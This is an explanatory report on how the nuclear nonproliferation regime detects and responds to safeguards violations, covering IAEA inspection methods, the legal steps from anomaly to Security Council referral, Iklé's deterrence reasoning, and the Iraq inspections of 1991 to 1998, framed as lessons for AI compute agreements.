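# How nuclear nonproliferation regimes respond to detected violations, and what this means for AI compute agreements

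## What nuclear safeguards watch for and who judges a breach

The nuclear nonproliferation regime is the set of treaties, inspections and export rules by which governments try to keep more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Its central treaty is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force in March 1970. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, founded in 1957, sends the inspectors. Several times, inspectors or intelligence services have found evidence of secret nuclear work, and governments have then had to decide how to respond. Those decisions now also matter to people working on international limits to the computing power behind AI, who have thought a good deal about detecting violations but much less about responding to them.

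### What states promise

The NPT divides its members into two classes. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China count as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. They promise not to hand weapons to anyone or help others make them. Every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and to let the IAEA verify this. In exchange, all members keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and all promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

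The treaty does not ban any particular kind of plant. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and a country may lawfully own them. So inspectors mostly ask whether the nuclear material is where the government says it is, and whether there is more somewhere else.

The IAEA's legal basis for asking is the comprehensive safeguards agreement that each non-nuclear-weapon state signs with it. The agreement covers all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities, whether or not the state has declared it. The state first reports its material, then sends regular updates. Inspectors visit the declared facilities to compare these reports with what they find. "Safeguards" is the general term for these checks.

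The agreement requires the IAEA to look for undeclared material but gives it few routine means of finding it. The Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement that the IAEA drew up after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret programme in 1991, adds more. A state that accepts it must report on uranium mines, fuel-cycle research, the manufacture of nuclear-related equipment and the buildings around its nuclear sites. Inspectors may visit places beyond the usual list on 24 hours' notice, or on two hours' notice for a building on a site where they are already working. The IAEA's staff will conclude that all the nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful use only if both documents are in force there.

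Olli Heinonen, who once ran the IAEA's Department of Safeguards, counts eight countries whose safeguards failures have come before the IAEA's governing board. None had an Additional Protocol in force at the time, according to his 2020 study for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards*. This is weaker evidence for the Protocol than it seems, because some of the cases predate its 1997 model text and a government with something to hide has a good reason not to sign.

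### How much material, and how quickly

Inspectors cannot account for every gram of nuclear material, so they need a measure of how much missing material matters. They use the "significant quantity", which the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022 edition) defines as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". For plutonium, it is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, it is an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235. For less enriched uranium, the figure rises to 75 kg of uranium-235, because the material would need further enrichment. These amounts allow for losses in processing, so they are not the same as the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

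The other half of the inspection goal is timeliness, for which the IAEA starts from "conversion time", its estimate of how long a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb.

| Starting material | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days |
| The same materials as oxides or other unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks |
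| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 3–12 months |

The conversion time estimates assume that a cheat has already built the conversion plants, rehearsed the process on substitute materials and tested the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. The shorter the conversion time, the more often inspectors need to come.

The IAEA's "detection time" is the time available for noticing a step on the path to a bomb, and it can extend to the end of that path. An alarm on the last day would still fall within the detection time but leave governments no time to act.

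### Where the evidence comes from

The oldest method is bookkeeping. Over a period, inspectors take the opening stock of material, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what is physically there at the end. The gap is "material unaccounted for":

(opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

At plants that handle powders and liquids, the gap is almost never zero because every scale and chemical assay has some error. Statisticians therefore estimate the gap's standard deviation, σ, and check whether the observed gap is too large for measurement error to explain. A common threshold is 3σ.

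The larger σ is, the more material someone could remove without raising an alarm. If a plant's σ is 2 kg of plutonium, the alarm threshold is 6 kg, and removing 8 kg, one significant quantity, would raise an alarm about 84 per cent of the time (on the usual assumption that the errors follow a normal distribution). At a much larger plant with a σ of 8 kg, the threshold is 24 kg, and the same removal would raise an alarm about 2 per cent of the time. The IAEA acknowledges in general terms that the chance of detecting this kind of diversion is low where inventories are very large or measurements are poor.

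A cheat can also leave the records unchanged and empty some of the containers. Inspectors measure a random sample of containers to detect this. If a store holds N containers and the cheat would have to empty D of them to collect one significant quantity, inspectors need to measure roughly N(1 − β^(1/D)) containers, where β is the risk of missing the theft that they accept. For 200 cans holding 1 kg of plutonium each, D is 8, and inspectors need to measure 51 cans to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting the theft.

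The IAEA relies on seals and cameras between visits because measuring everything again at each visit would be impractical. An electronic seal logs each time someone opens it, and a simpler metal one carries unique markings that show tampering. Together with inspectors' own observations, seals and cameras provide "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record that the material measured last time has not been moved or replaced. If a seal breaks or a camera fails, inspectors have to measure again to find out whether any material is missing, because the failure alone does not show that it is.

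Swab samples can reveal nuclear activity missing from a state's accounts. An inspector wipes a surface with ultraclean cotton, and a laboratory examines individual particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across. The mix of isotopes in a single particle can reveal an undeclared enrichment level or chemical separation of plutonium. The method is sensitive enough that contamination is a real worry, so the team also swabs its own hands and clothing before going in.

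None of this helps much in finding a building that the inspectors don't know about. For that, the IAEA buys commercial satellite images, reads scientific papers and trade records, and accepts information from other governments, including intelligence. Heinonen writes in the UNIDIR study that finding a clandestine plant usually takes intelligence capabilities that the IAEA does not have. The agency therefore depends on governments that have their own interests, and its staff have to check the information they receive against the agency's own findings before acting on it.

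### An invented case, from swab to Security Council

Suppose a country, Norland, has a comprehensive safeguards agreement and declares that its enrichment plant never enriches uranium above 5 per cent uranium-235. An inspector swabs a valve at the plant, and weeks later the laboratory reports uranium particles enriched to 30 per cent.

The result goes to the group of IAEA staff who evaluate everything known about Norland. They rule out contamination by the sampling team, then ask Norland's government about the result. Many inconsistencies are resolved at about this stage as clerical errors or misread forms, and inspectors call these "discrepancies". An inconsistency that could indicate diversion, or that prevents the IAEA from reaching a conclusion about the country, is called an "anomaly" and is reported to the Director General. Up to this point the work is technical, and the Secretariat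 (the IAEA's staff, including the inspectors and the Director General) makes the decisions.

Norland replies that it bought the valves second-hand abroad and that the particles came with them. This could well be true, and inspectors can test it by asking for the shipping papers, swabbing other valves from the same batch, and asking the supplier's government whether the supplier's plant ever enriched uranium to 30 per cent. Inspectors can judge on technical grounds whether the story fits the particles, but how much Norland shows them is a political choice by its government. If Norland hands over the papers but refuses to open the warehouse where it says it stored the valves, and the IAEA has a right to go there, the refusal is itself an anomaly. The Director General can also request a special inspection, which can reach undeclared places, when ordinary inspections don't provide adequate information.

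Norland still refuses, so the Director General reports to the Board of Governors, the 35 member governments that decide whether a state has failed to comply. Safeguards, legal and policy staff draft the report together. Its timing and wording are less purely technical than its contents, because everyone involved knows how the Board may react to the phrase "unable to verify".

The Board's decision is political, though it rests on technical evidence. The governors can take note of the report and wait, or they can tell Norland that opening the warehouse is essential and urgent. They can also make a non-compliance finding, a formal decision that Norland has breached its safeguards agreement. They must first give Norland "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure them. That phrase sets no deadline, while the conversion times in the table are weeks or months. Governors friendly to Norland will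 want to give it as much time as they can.

After a finding of breach, the Board calls on Norland to correct it and can report the matter to the UN Security Council, a step known as referral. Lawyers disagree about whether the Board must do so. The IAEA's own penalties are weak. It can cut off its technical assistance, direct member governments to reduce theirs, ask for the return of materials and equipment supplied to Norland, and suspend Norland's rights as a member. These measures have little effect on a country that receives little from the IAEA, and the agency cannot fine anyone, block trade or send troops.

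Stronger measures have to come from the Security Council or from governments acting on their own, and the decision to impose them is entirely political. The Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, but a referral does not oblige it to do so. Any of its five permanent members, the same five countries that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states, can veto a resolution.

### Anomaly, breach, finding, weapons programme

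News reports often confuse four things that are distinct in the Norland case. The 30 per cent particles were an anomaly, something unusual that might have an innocent cause. If Norland had enriched that uranium without declaring it, it was in breach of its agreement from that day, whether or not anyone noticed. There was no finding of non-compliance until the Board made one. None of these proves that Norland was building a bomb.

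The Board does not always find a state non-compliant when it breaches its safeguards obligations. South Korea and Egypt both failed to declare nuclear material or activities, and the Board treated the failures as serious but did not find either country non-compliant. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, a paper for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, counts six states that the IAEA has reported to the Security Council: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. He reads "non-compliance" as a material breach, one that bears on the purpose of the agreement and is serious enough for the Council's attention. He found it surprising that the term had no accepted definition, and suggested using the coming revision of the IAEA's glossary to help define it. The revised edition defines non-compliance as a state's violation of its obligations under its safeguards agreement.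 Read literally, that covers a late form as well as a hidden enrichment plant, so the Board still has to decide case by case which violations count.

A finding does not require proof of a weapons programme. Under a comprehensive agreement, "diversion" means taking nuclear material out of peaceful use for weapons or "for purposes unknown". The definition includes unknown purposes because inspectors are very unlikely to find a finished bomb. The Board may act when the IAEA cannot verify that there has been no diversion, and Carlson thinks a state that blocks inspectors gives the Board sufficient grounds to act. But he does not think the Board can conclude that material went to a weapon just because nobody knows where it went. The Board needs evidence that makes diversion more likely than not, and the IAEA has to investigate any reasonable explanation the state offers. This standard is workable,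 but governments acting in good faith can apply it to the same evidence and disagree.

The IAEA also has no authority to decide whether a country has broken the NPT as a whole. According to the UNIDIR study, it can rule only on the safeguards agreement. So even after a non-compliance finding, other governments have to judge for themselves whether Norland broke its promise never to make nuclear weapons.

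## The response written into the rules, 1946 to 1972

A report on Norland would end up at the Security Council, where any of five governments could veto a penalty. The first plan for international control of atomic energy would have removed that veto.

### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the plan in June 1946. It called for an international authority with "managerial control or ownership" of all potentially dangerous atomic activities, as Finkelstein recounts in *Arms inspection* (1962). A government would have broken the agreement simply by building its own enrichment plant. Under the NPT the same plant can be lawful, so a breach is harder to recognise.

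Baruch also wanted punishment to be certain, so he proposed that no government be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the atomic agreement. The veto would have stayed in place for everything else.

The Soviet Union answered the same month with a plan that began with disarmament. Governments would renounce the bomb, stop making it and destroy all existing stocks within three months of the treaty's entry into force. Over the following six months they would pass laws to punish violations. This left punishment to national governments, including any government that had cheated.

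The two sides argued mostly about whether the controls or the ban should come first. The United States, which had the only atomic bombs, would give them up only once a control system was working. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to open its territory to foreigners while its rival was still armed. It would accept controls only after the ban had taken effect, which would have left the United States disarmed and unable to check that anyone else had complied. Finkelstein, then a vice-president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, adds that Soviet military strength depended on secrecy far more than Western strength did, so inspection would have harmed Moscow more.

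Giving up the veto would also have hurt the Soviet Union more than the United States. Most UN members in 1946 tended to side with the United States, and without a veto they could have decided when to punish the Soviet Union. In December 1946 the Commission approved a report based on Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet agreement, and it went no further.

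Baruch's clause might not have achieved much against a great power. Even if the Council had voted to punish one, other great powers would have had to carry out the punishment, and that might have meant war. The clause would have made more difference to smaller countries with a friend among the permanent members. All six states that the IAEA has since reported to the Council have been smaller countries.

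### What the IAEA's Statute provides

The United States later dropped the idea of international ownership. The governments that wrote the IAEA's Statute, which opened for signature in October 1956, settled for inspecting plants that countries would own themselves. They put the response to a breach into one paragraph, Article XII.C, which works as follows:

1. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors.
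2. The Board must call on the state to remedy at once any non-compliance that it finds.
3. The Board must report the non-compliance to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.
4. If the state does not fully correct the problem "within a reasonable time", the Board may cut off assistance and call for the return of materials and equipment.
5. The IAEA may also suspend the state's rights as a member. This takes a recommendation from the Board and a two-thirds vote of the General Conference, in which every member has one vote, and it applies only to a state that has "persistently violated" its obligations.

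The IAEA Statute makes reports of violations mandatory ("shall") and penalties optional ("may"). On a plain reading, the IAEA must report a violation to the Security Council without waiting to see whether the state corrects it. The General Conference has to approve the IAEA's other reports to the UN, but the Statute exempts reports of violations, so the wider membership cannot delay them.

No government has a veto on the Board. A finding needs a simple majority of the governors present and voting, and abstentions do not count, so fewer than half of the 35 governors can be enough. In this respect the Board is closer to what Baruch wanted than the Security Council is, but it has much less power to punish.

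The weakness of the IAEA's penalties makes more sense given what governments expected the agency to become. The Statute has long provisions for members to hand nuclear material to the agency, which would store and guard it and supply it to countries that needed it. Article XII.C calls the country under inspection "the recipient State". Recalling material would have been a serious threat to a country that ran its reactors on IAEA fuel. But governments and companies came to trade mostly with each other, and few countries ever depended on the agency for much.

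The Statute also requires the IAEA to notify the Security Council if its work raises a question that falls within the Council's responsibilities, whether or not the Board has found anyone non-compliant.

### Acting without proof of a bomb

The NPT required its non-nuclear-weapon members to accept safeguards but left the details to be negotiated. A committee of about 50 states met 82 times between June 1970 and March 1971 to work them out (Vestergaard, 2016, *The History of the Starting Point*). It produced the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), which specialists call INFCIRC/153 after its document number. This document is the model for every comprehensive safeguards agreement. Individual agreements can follow it closely. In the text that East Germany printed in its law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1972), the model's paragraphs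 18 and 19 appear as Articles 18 and 19.

Under paragraph 18, if the Board decides that an action by the state is "essential and urgent" for verifying that no material has gone into weapons, it can call on the state to take that action without delay. The state cannot put this off by starting a legal dispute. Without that rule it could try, because the model agreement lets either side take most disagreements to a panel of three arbitrators, and each side has 30 days just to name its arbitrator.

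Under paragraph 19, the Board may report a state to the Security Council if it finds that the IAEA "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion" to nuclear weapons, so a finding needs no proof of a weapons programme. The paragraph applies to all material "required to be safeguarded", including material the state never declared. Before acting, the Board must consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it. The state cannot take the resulting finding to arbitration.

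Read literally, paragraph 19 would apply to far too many countries. Where no Additional Protocol is in force, the IAEA does not conclude that a country has no undeclared material, so in that sense it is "not able to verify" the absence of diversion in many countries that nobody suspects of anything. The Board must need some further reason to act, and Carlson looks for it in the negotiating record. The committee doubted that the IAEA could ever prove diversion, so it wanted the Board to be able to act on sufficient suspicion. It also wanted to protect states from being reported over trivial matters. The opportunity to reassure the Board serves both aims, because an innocent state can use it to clear itself, and a state that fails to use it strengthens the case against it.

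The phrase "purposes unknown" comes from paragraph 28, which sets out what safeguards should detect. Carlson leaves its interpretation to the Board. To decide whether suspicion is strong enough, he uses a more-likely-than-not test, taken from the usual practice of international fact-finding. He would presume that undeclared material or activity may be part of a plan to divert, so the state would have to show otherwise. How hard this is depends on the type and amount of material, whether it would fit a plausible route to a weapon, and any sign of weapons research. A government could probably explain some forgotten laboratory samples much more easily than a hidden enrichment plant, where Carlson expects that the Board would see diversion as the most likely explanation.

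Carlson's test applies to a conclusion that diversion happened. A conclusion that the IAEA cannot rule out diversion seems to require a lower standard, but the text does not specify how much lower. This omission matters less when a state refuses to cooperate, because Carlson treats refusal as a material breach by itself.

The wording of paragraph 19 has also caused disagreement about whether the Board must report a breach to the Security Council. Under the Statute the Board "shall" report non-compliance, while under paragraph 19 it "may". One could read the later, more specific text as giving the Board a choice. Carlson thinks the drafters used "may" only to confirm that the Board has the power to act on strong suspicion, and that the Board must report non-compliance once it has found it.

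His main evidence is a review of the negotiations, prepared by American participants for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. They completed it in 1984, and the agency kept it classified until 1996, according to *INFCIRC 153 after 25 years* (1997). Participants and experts from other countries checked it before the Americans finalised it. The official records are not public and seem to have been incomplete, so the review may be the best evidence available, but it is mostly one delegation's account. Whether the Board must report matters in practice, because a Board with a choice can hold back a report in exchange for cooperation.

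### The Security Council and the right to leave

The Security Council's strongest powers come from Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The Council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order all UN members to cut trade, transport, communications or diplomatic relations with a country. If it considers such measures inadequate, it can authorise force. A decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and a permanent member can block it by voting against it but not by abstaining.

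Chapter VII does not tie these powers to arms control treaties, so the Council can act even against a country that the IAEA has never reported. The Statute and the NPT also do not specify which penalty should follow which breach. The Acronym Institute notes that the final text of the NPT came largely from negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Both had vetoes on the Council, and neither had an obvious reason to give up control over when it would have to act.

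Article X of the NPT also allows any member to withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must give three months' notice to the other members and the Security Council, and explain what the events are. No other government has to accept its reasons. North Korea was the first to announce its withdrawal, in 1993.

Leaving the treaty also ends inspections under the comprehensive safeguards agreement, which remains in force only as long as the state belongs to the NPT. The state's older safeguards agreements, which usually cover particular reactors or supplies, could then apply again, because the model agreement lets a state suspend them only while the comprehensive one is in force. Under general treaty law, a state remains responsible for breaches it committed before it left.

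The three-month notice period gives the Council some time to respond, but the IAEA estimates that only uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent would take longer than that to turn into bomb components. A country could therefore build up plutonium or highly enriched uranium lawfully under inspection, give notice, and be within weeks of a bomb when the inspectors left. It might never have to deceive anyone, and the rules on non-compliance would not apply because it would have complied throughout. Only the Council or individual governments could respond, and they would have to call the withdrawal itself a threat to the peace.

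### Iklé's question

Paragraph 28 of the model agreement gives safeguards a second aim besides detection: "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection". A decade earlier, Fred Iklé, an analyst who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had argued that the risk of detection does not deter anyone by itself. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Iklé (1960) reasoned that a government tempted to cheat compares what it would gain with what would happen to it if others found out, so even excellent inspectors will not stop a government that expects little to happen.

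Fred Iklé developed the argument in "After Detection—What?", an article in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) summarises the article and compares it with the forty years that followed. Iklé was writing mainly about a proposed ban on nuclear tests, with the Soviet Union as the likely violator. He wanted governments to study how a violator might escape the penalty as carefully as they studied how it might escape detection, because a violator could hope to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

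Iklé's RAND study considers four responses to a detected violation: the reaction of world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, its military measures to restore the earlier situation, and measures that go beyond restoration. He expected little from world opinion. Governments would have to turn public anger into military budgets or political pressure before the public forgot, and he doubted that they could. He also thought the evidence would have to strike people as authoritative and impartial. The safeguards rules of 1972 make it harder to put such evidence before the public. The IAEA can give its Board specific information about a country, but it can publish even a summary of the material under safeguards only if the Board decides to and the states directly concerned agree.

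Injured countries have their own reasons not to respond to a violation. By the time they discover it, the violation has already happened, and responding may put other policies at risk. Iklé thought these policies could seem "more promising and important than countering an accomplished evasion". A government in trade talks with the violator, for example, might prefer to believe its excuses.

The problem is worse in a treaty with many members, because most of them are not harmed by a violation. Roberts observed in 2001 that Middle Eastern members of the NPT had shown little interest in restoring North Korea's compliance, and East Asian members little interest in restoring Iraq's. He also suspected that some governments disputed American evidence because arguing was easier than joining in sanctions. They also had reason to doubt the evidence, since several American accusations about other countries'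 weapons had failed to convince even allies.

Iklé thought economic and political sanctions could help, but that they would affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones and would probably fail without military measures behind them. One of the two kinds of military measures he described was restorative, meaning that it put the injured country back where it would have been without the agreement. If one side secretly tests a weapon, for example, the other resumes its own tests. A government that expects nothing worse has little to lose by cheating. Iklé described the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even", because the cheat gains an advantage if nobody catches it or nobody reacts, and otherwise the two sides are level again.

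Punitive measures leave the violator worse off than if it had complied. Iklé had in mind a large and lasting increase in military spending by the injured side, which would come to see the violator as an aggressor and stop relying on negotiated limits. The injured side's citizens would pay more for defence and face a greater risk of an arms race, and a potential violator might well doubt that they would accept both.

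The argument needs some adjustment for the NPT. In a test ban between two nuclear powers, either can restore the balance by testing again. Most NPT members have no weapons programme to resume and would have to break or leave the treaty to start one. For them, restoring the balance mostly means getting the violator to give up what it has gained, which is harder because the violator must cooperate or be forced to.

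### The arithmetic of deterrence

A short calculation shows how much the response matters. Let p be the probability that others detect the violation, and r the probability that they respond once they have detected it. G is what the cheat gains if nobody responds. L is the penalty, meaning how much worse off the cheat ends up than if it had complied. Suppose that any response also cancels the gain. The cheat then loses L with probability pr and keeps G the rest of the time, so on average it can expect

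(1 − pr)G − prL

Cheating fails to pay when this is negative, which means when

L > G(1 − pr)/pr

The table applies this to some illustrative numbers.

| Probability of detection (p) | Probability of response (r) | Penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | more than 4.6G |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | more than 4.0G |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | more than 1.8G |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | more than 1.2G |

The penalty has to be more than four and a half times the gain when inspectors are excellent but governments are irresolute (the top row), and only slightly larger than the gain when inspectors are mediocre but governments are resolute (the bottom row). In the top-row case, perfect detection would reduce the required penalty only to four times the gain, while doubling the chance of a response would reduce it to less than twice the gain.

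With restorative measures, L is zero. The cheat's expected result is then (1 − pr)G, which puts Iklé's coin toss in algebraic form and is positive unless detection and response are both certain.

Sanctions do not take away a working bomb, so it is optimistic to assume that a response cancels the gain from cheating. If the response cancels none of the gain, the penalty must exceed G/pr to deter cheating, which is 5.6G for the top row and 2.2G for the bottom row. Late responses therefore need to be much harsher to deter cheating equally well.

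Governments may also be less likely to impose harsher penalties. Suppose p is 0.9 and governments would impose a penalty of 5G with probability 0.2, which is just enough to deter cheating. If they threaten 10G instead, but are half as likely to carry it out because it would also hurt them more, cheating becomes worthwhile again, though only barely.

The model treats detection and response as separate, but in practice they affect each other. Clear evidence makes a violation harder for governments to ignore, so better inspection can raise r as well as p. Inspection can also reduce the gain from cheating by forcing the cheat to work slowly and in secret. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) uses a framework in which verification affects both the chance of detection and the value of evasion to the cheat. These effects are good reasons to keep funding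 inspectors even where the response is weak.

The calculation also applies only to governments that want to cheat. Most NPT members probably have little use for a bomb, and for them G may be zero or less, in which case no threat is necessary. Roberts notes that the United States joined more than 30 arms control measures in the four decades after Iklé's article, which suggests that its presidents did not think violations were bad enough to give up on such agreements. That is fair evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Iklé, but we can learn little from it about the few governments determined to break their promises.

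G may be enormous for those governments. A ruler who thinks that only a bomb will keep him in power may accept almost any penalty other countries are willing to impose. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, a historical study of Iklé's question, examines four cases: the Versailles limits on Germany, a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, Iraq and North Korea. The institute lists questions for such cases, including whether the violator had more at stake than those trying to stop it, and what means it had to fend off or withstand their response.

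## Iraq: inspections imposed by the Security Council, 1991 to 2003

In July 1991 the IAEA's Board made its first finding of non-compliance, against Iraq. Under the IAEA's Statute, the Board judges compliance before the Security Council acts, but in Iraq's case the Council acted first. In April, when a US-led coalition had just driven the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, the Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire.

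### The hidden programme

Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1969. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors visited the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre near Baghdad twice a year to check two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. In *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, Thorne (1992), who led a later inspection team, writes that these facilities took up little more than a quarter of the site. The prewar inspectors found no problem with the material Iraq had declared.

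Elsewhere at Tuwaitha, Iraqi scientists were working on a bomb. "Sanctions with Inspectors", in Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025), dates a dedicated weapons group there to 1987. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein had put more resources into the programme and hidden it better. His scientists tried several ways of enriching uranium and got furthest with electromagnetic separation. A magnet bends a beam of uranium ions, and the lighter uranium-235 curves slightly more sharply than the rest, so a collector can catch it separately. The United States had used such machines (calutrons) in the Manhattan Project and later abandoned them. Iraq first separated isotopes electromagnetically in January 1986.

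Other governments knew little about any of this. American aircraft wrecked Tuwaitha in early 1991, but US officials were still surprised after the war by how much Iraq had built. Pauly cites two historians of the programme who think Iraq would probably have acquired nuclear weapons in the 1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait.

### The Council's terms

Resolution 687, of 3 April 1991, required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and any missile with a range above 150 km. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to handle the chemical, biological and missile work, and assigned the nuclear work to Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General. Blix set up a six-person unit, the Action Team, which borrowed inspectors from the IAEA and weapons experts from governments.

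According to Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert!*, a study of how the IAEA reports violations, the Council gave the job to Blix rather than to the IAEA so that the Board would not be involved. Iraq was a member of the Board, and the United States feared that Iraq and its friends there would obstruct decisions.

The inspectors could go anywhere in Iraq and remove or destroy what they found. According to an Oxford lecture by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2023), the American ambassador who oversaw the drafting said that the resolution treated Iraq as a defeated country with no sovereign right to resist. If Iraq broke the terms, the ceasefire would lapse and the coalition could resume the war. The trade embargo, which the Council had imposed when Iraq invaded Kuwait, would also continue until the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed. Several of the governments that would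 make that decision had just fought Iraq.

### How inspectors found it

In its first declaration, on 18 April, Iraq denied having any material usable in nuclear weapons. Nine days later it admitted to having some. Braut-Hegghammer says Iraqi weapons scientists had advised telling the inspectors everything, because nobody could hide programmes with thousands of employees. Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and one of the most powerful men in the government, overruled them, so Iraq would disclose only what he thought foreigners already knew. Officials had a few weeks to hide the rest.

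The first inspection team arrived in May and found wrecked buildings stripped of equipment. At one site, the Iraqis seemed to have done further damage after the bombing and scattered debris to hide evidence. At another, Tarmiya, the electricity supply was far too large for a transformer factory, which is what Iraq said the site was. David Kay, who led the second team, later said that the first team's report would still have stated, in the IAEA's usual mild style, that the inspectors had seen everything and the Iraqis had nothing. Blix never issued the report because later events made it obsolete.

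As soon as the first team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs near Tuwaitha. New information about an electromagnetic programme, generally credited to an Iraqi defector, surfaced at about this time. Veterans of the Manhattan Project's calutron work then studied photographs of Tarmiya, and the discs turned out to be calutron magnets.

The second inspection team went looking for the magnets. Guards at one military camp kept the inspectors out for three days, and by then the magnets were gone. The inspectors then arrived unannounced at another camp, where guards again refused them entry. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back gate. Two others drove round the camp, caught up with nearly a hundred heavy vehicles, some carrying the equipment in plain view, and photographed them.

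On 7 July Iraq declared three enrichment methods and nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. It also admitted separating a few grams of plutonium. Blix told the Board that Iraq had broken its safeguards agreement, and on 18 July the Board agreed by 31 votes to one, with Iraq voting against and three members abstaining. The Board reported the breach to the Security Council, which had known about it for weeks. In August the Council passed Resolution 707, which demanded unrestricted access for the inspectors and ordered Iraq to stop all nuclear work except the use of isotopes in fields such as medicine.

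Iraq continued to obstruct inspections, most famously in a Baghdad car park. In September the sixth team, acting on intelligence, entered two buildings from which Iraq had secretly run its bomb project and found many documents that officials had failed to remove. The inspectors took most of them, and Iraqi officials refused to let the team leave the car park unless it returned the documents. The team stayed from 24 to 28 September, by Thorne's chronology. Television crews broadcast the standoff around the world, and Iraq eventually gave way.

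One of the documents was a progress report on an implosion bomb, including work on the initiator, which releases neutrons to start the chain reaction. Within a month Iraq admitted to weapons research. Thorne credits the team's perseverance, and the publicity must have helped. But ordinary IAEA inspectors would have had no right to take the documents, and no embargo or threat of renewed war would have backed them if the host government objected.

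### Dismantling, and a surprise in 1995

Inspectors began destroying equipment in October 1991. They crushed centrifuge parts in a press and had the magnets cut up with a plasma cutter that the Iraqis had developed. They filled radiation-shielded work cells with cement. In 1992 they supervised the demolition of buildings at Al Atheer, the main weapons laboratory. The last declared weapons-grade material, used reactor fuel partly buried under rubble, left Iraq in February 1994, according to the IAEA.

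By late 1993 many people thought the nuclear case was nearly over. According to a United Nations report (1992), Iraqi officials had told inspectors as early as February 1992 that they were "anxious to turn the page". Down To Earth's *N weapons destroyed* (1993) reported that Robert Kelly, who led an IAEA team, said the following year that there was little left to find and no technical reason to keep sanctions because of the nuclear programme. After talks in October 1993, the IAEA was ready to regard Iraq's disclosures as complete once it had verified some final information about suppliers.

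On 7 August 1995, Hussein Kamil fled to Jordan and talked to UN inspectors and American intelligence officers. Iraq had put biological agents into missile warheads, though it had denied this only weeks before. After invading Kuwait, it had also begun a crash programme to build a nuclear bomb within six months. Iraqi officials rushed to give their own account. They packed documents into boxes, locked them in a henhouse on Kamil's farm, and hinted that inspectors should look there.

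According to exportcontrols.info, the crash programme was to use highly enriched uranium from Iraq's research reactors, which inspectors had been counting at Tuwaitha. They came every six months, which is longer than the IAEA estimates it would take to convert such fuel, fresh or used, into weapon components. Iraq could therefore have removed the fuel the day after an inspection and worked on it for months before anyone noticed. Kelly had been right that little equipment remained in 1993, but he and his colleagues had not known about the plan to divert material under their seals.

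### The Council divides

Iraq's cooperation depended on the hope that the embargo would end. The United States and Britain insisted that Iraq disarm completely before sanctions were lifted, while France and Russia wanted to lift them step by step as Iraq complied. Saddam's government exploited this division by publicising in great detail what Iraqis were suffering under sanctions, with "devastating effect", according to *The Gulf War's Afterlife* (2021).

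American officials also gave Iraq reason to think that nothing it did would be enough to end the sanctions. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US Secretary of State, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. In October 1998 Congress passed a law making Saddam's removal official US policy. Saddam told his advisers that he could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

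The IAEA faced the same pressures when it tried to close the nuclear file in 1997. Before it issued a 95-page summary of six years' work, the American and British ambassadors told Blix to "stick to the facts" and leave conclusions about compliance to the Council. They feared that a favourable report would strengthen the case against sanctions. France, Russia and China wanted the IAEA to stop investigating the past and only monitor. Blix reported that Iraq's latest declaration did not differ significantly from the inspectors' own conclusions. He told Council members privately that they could declare the nuclear part of Resolution 687 fulfilled, but they never did.

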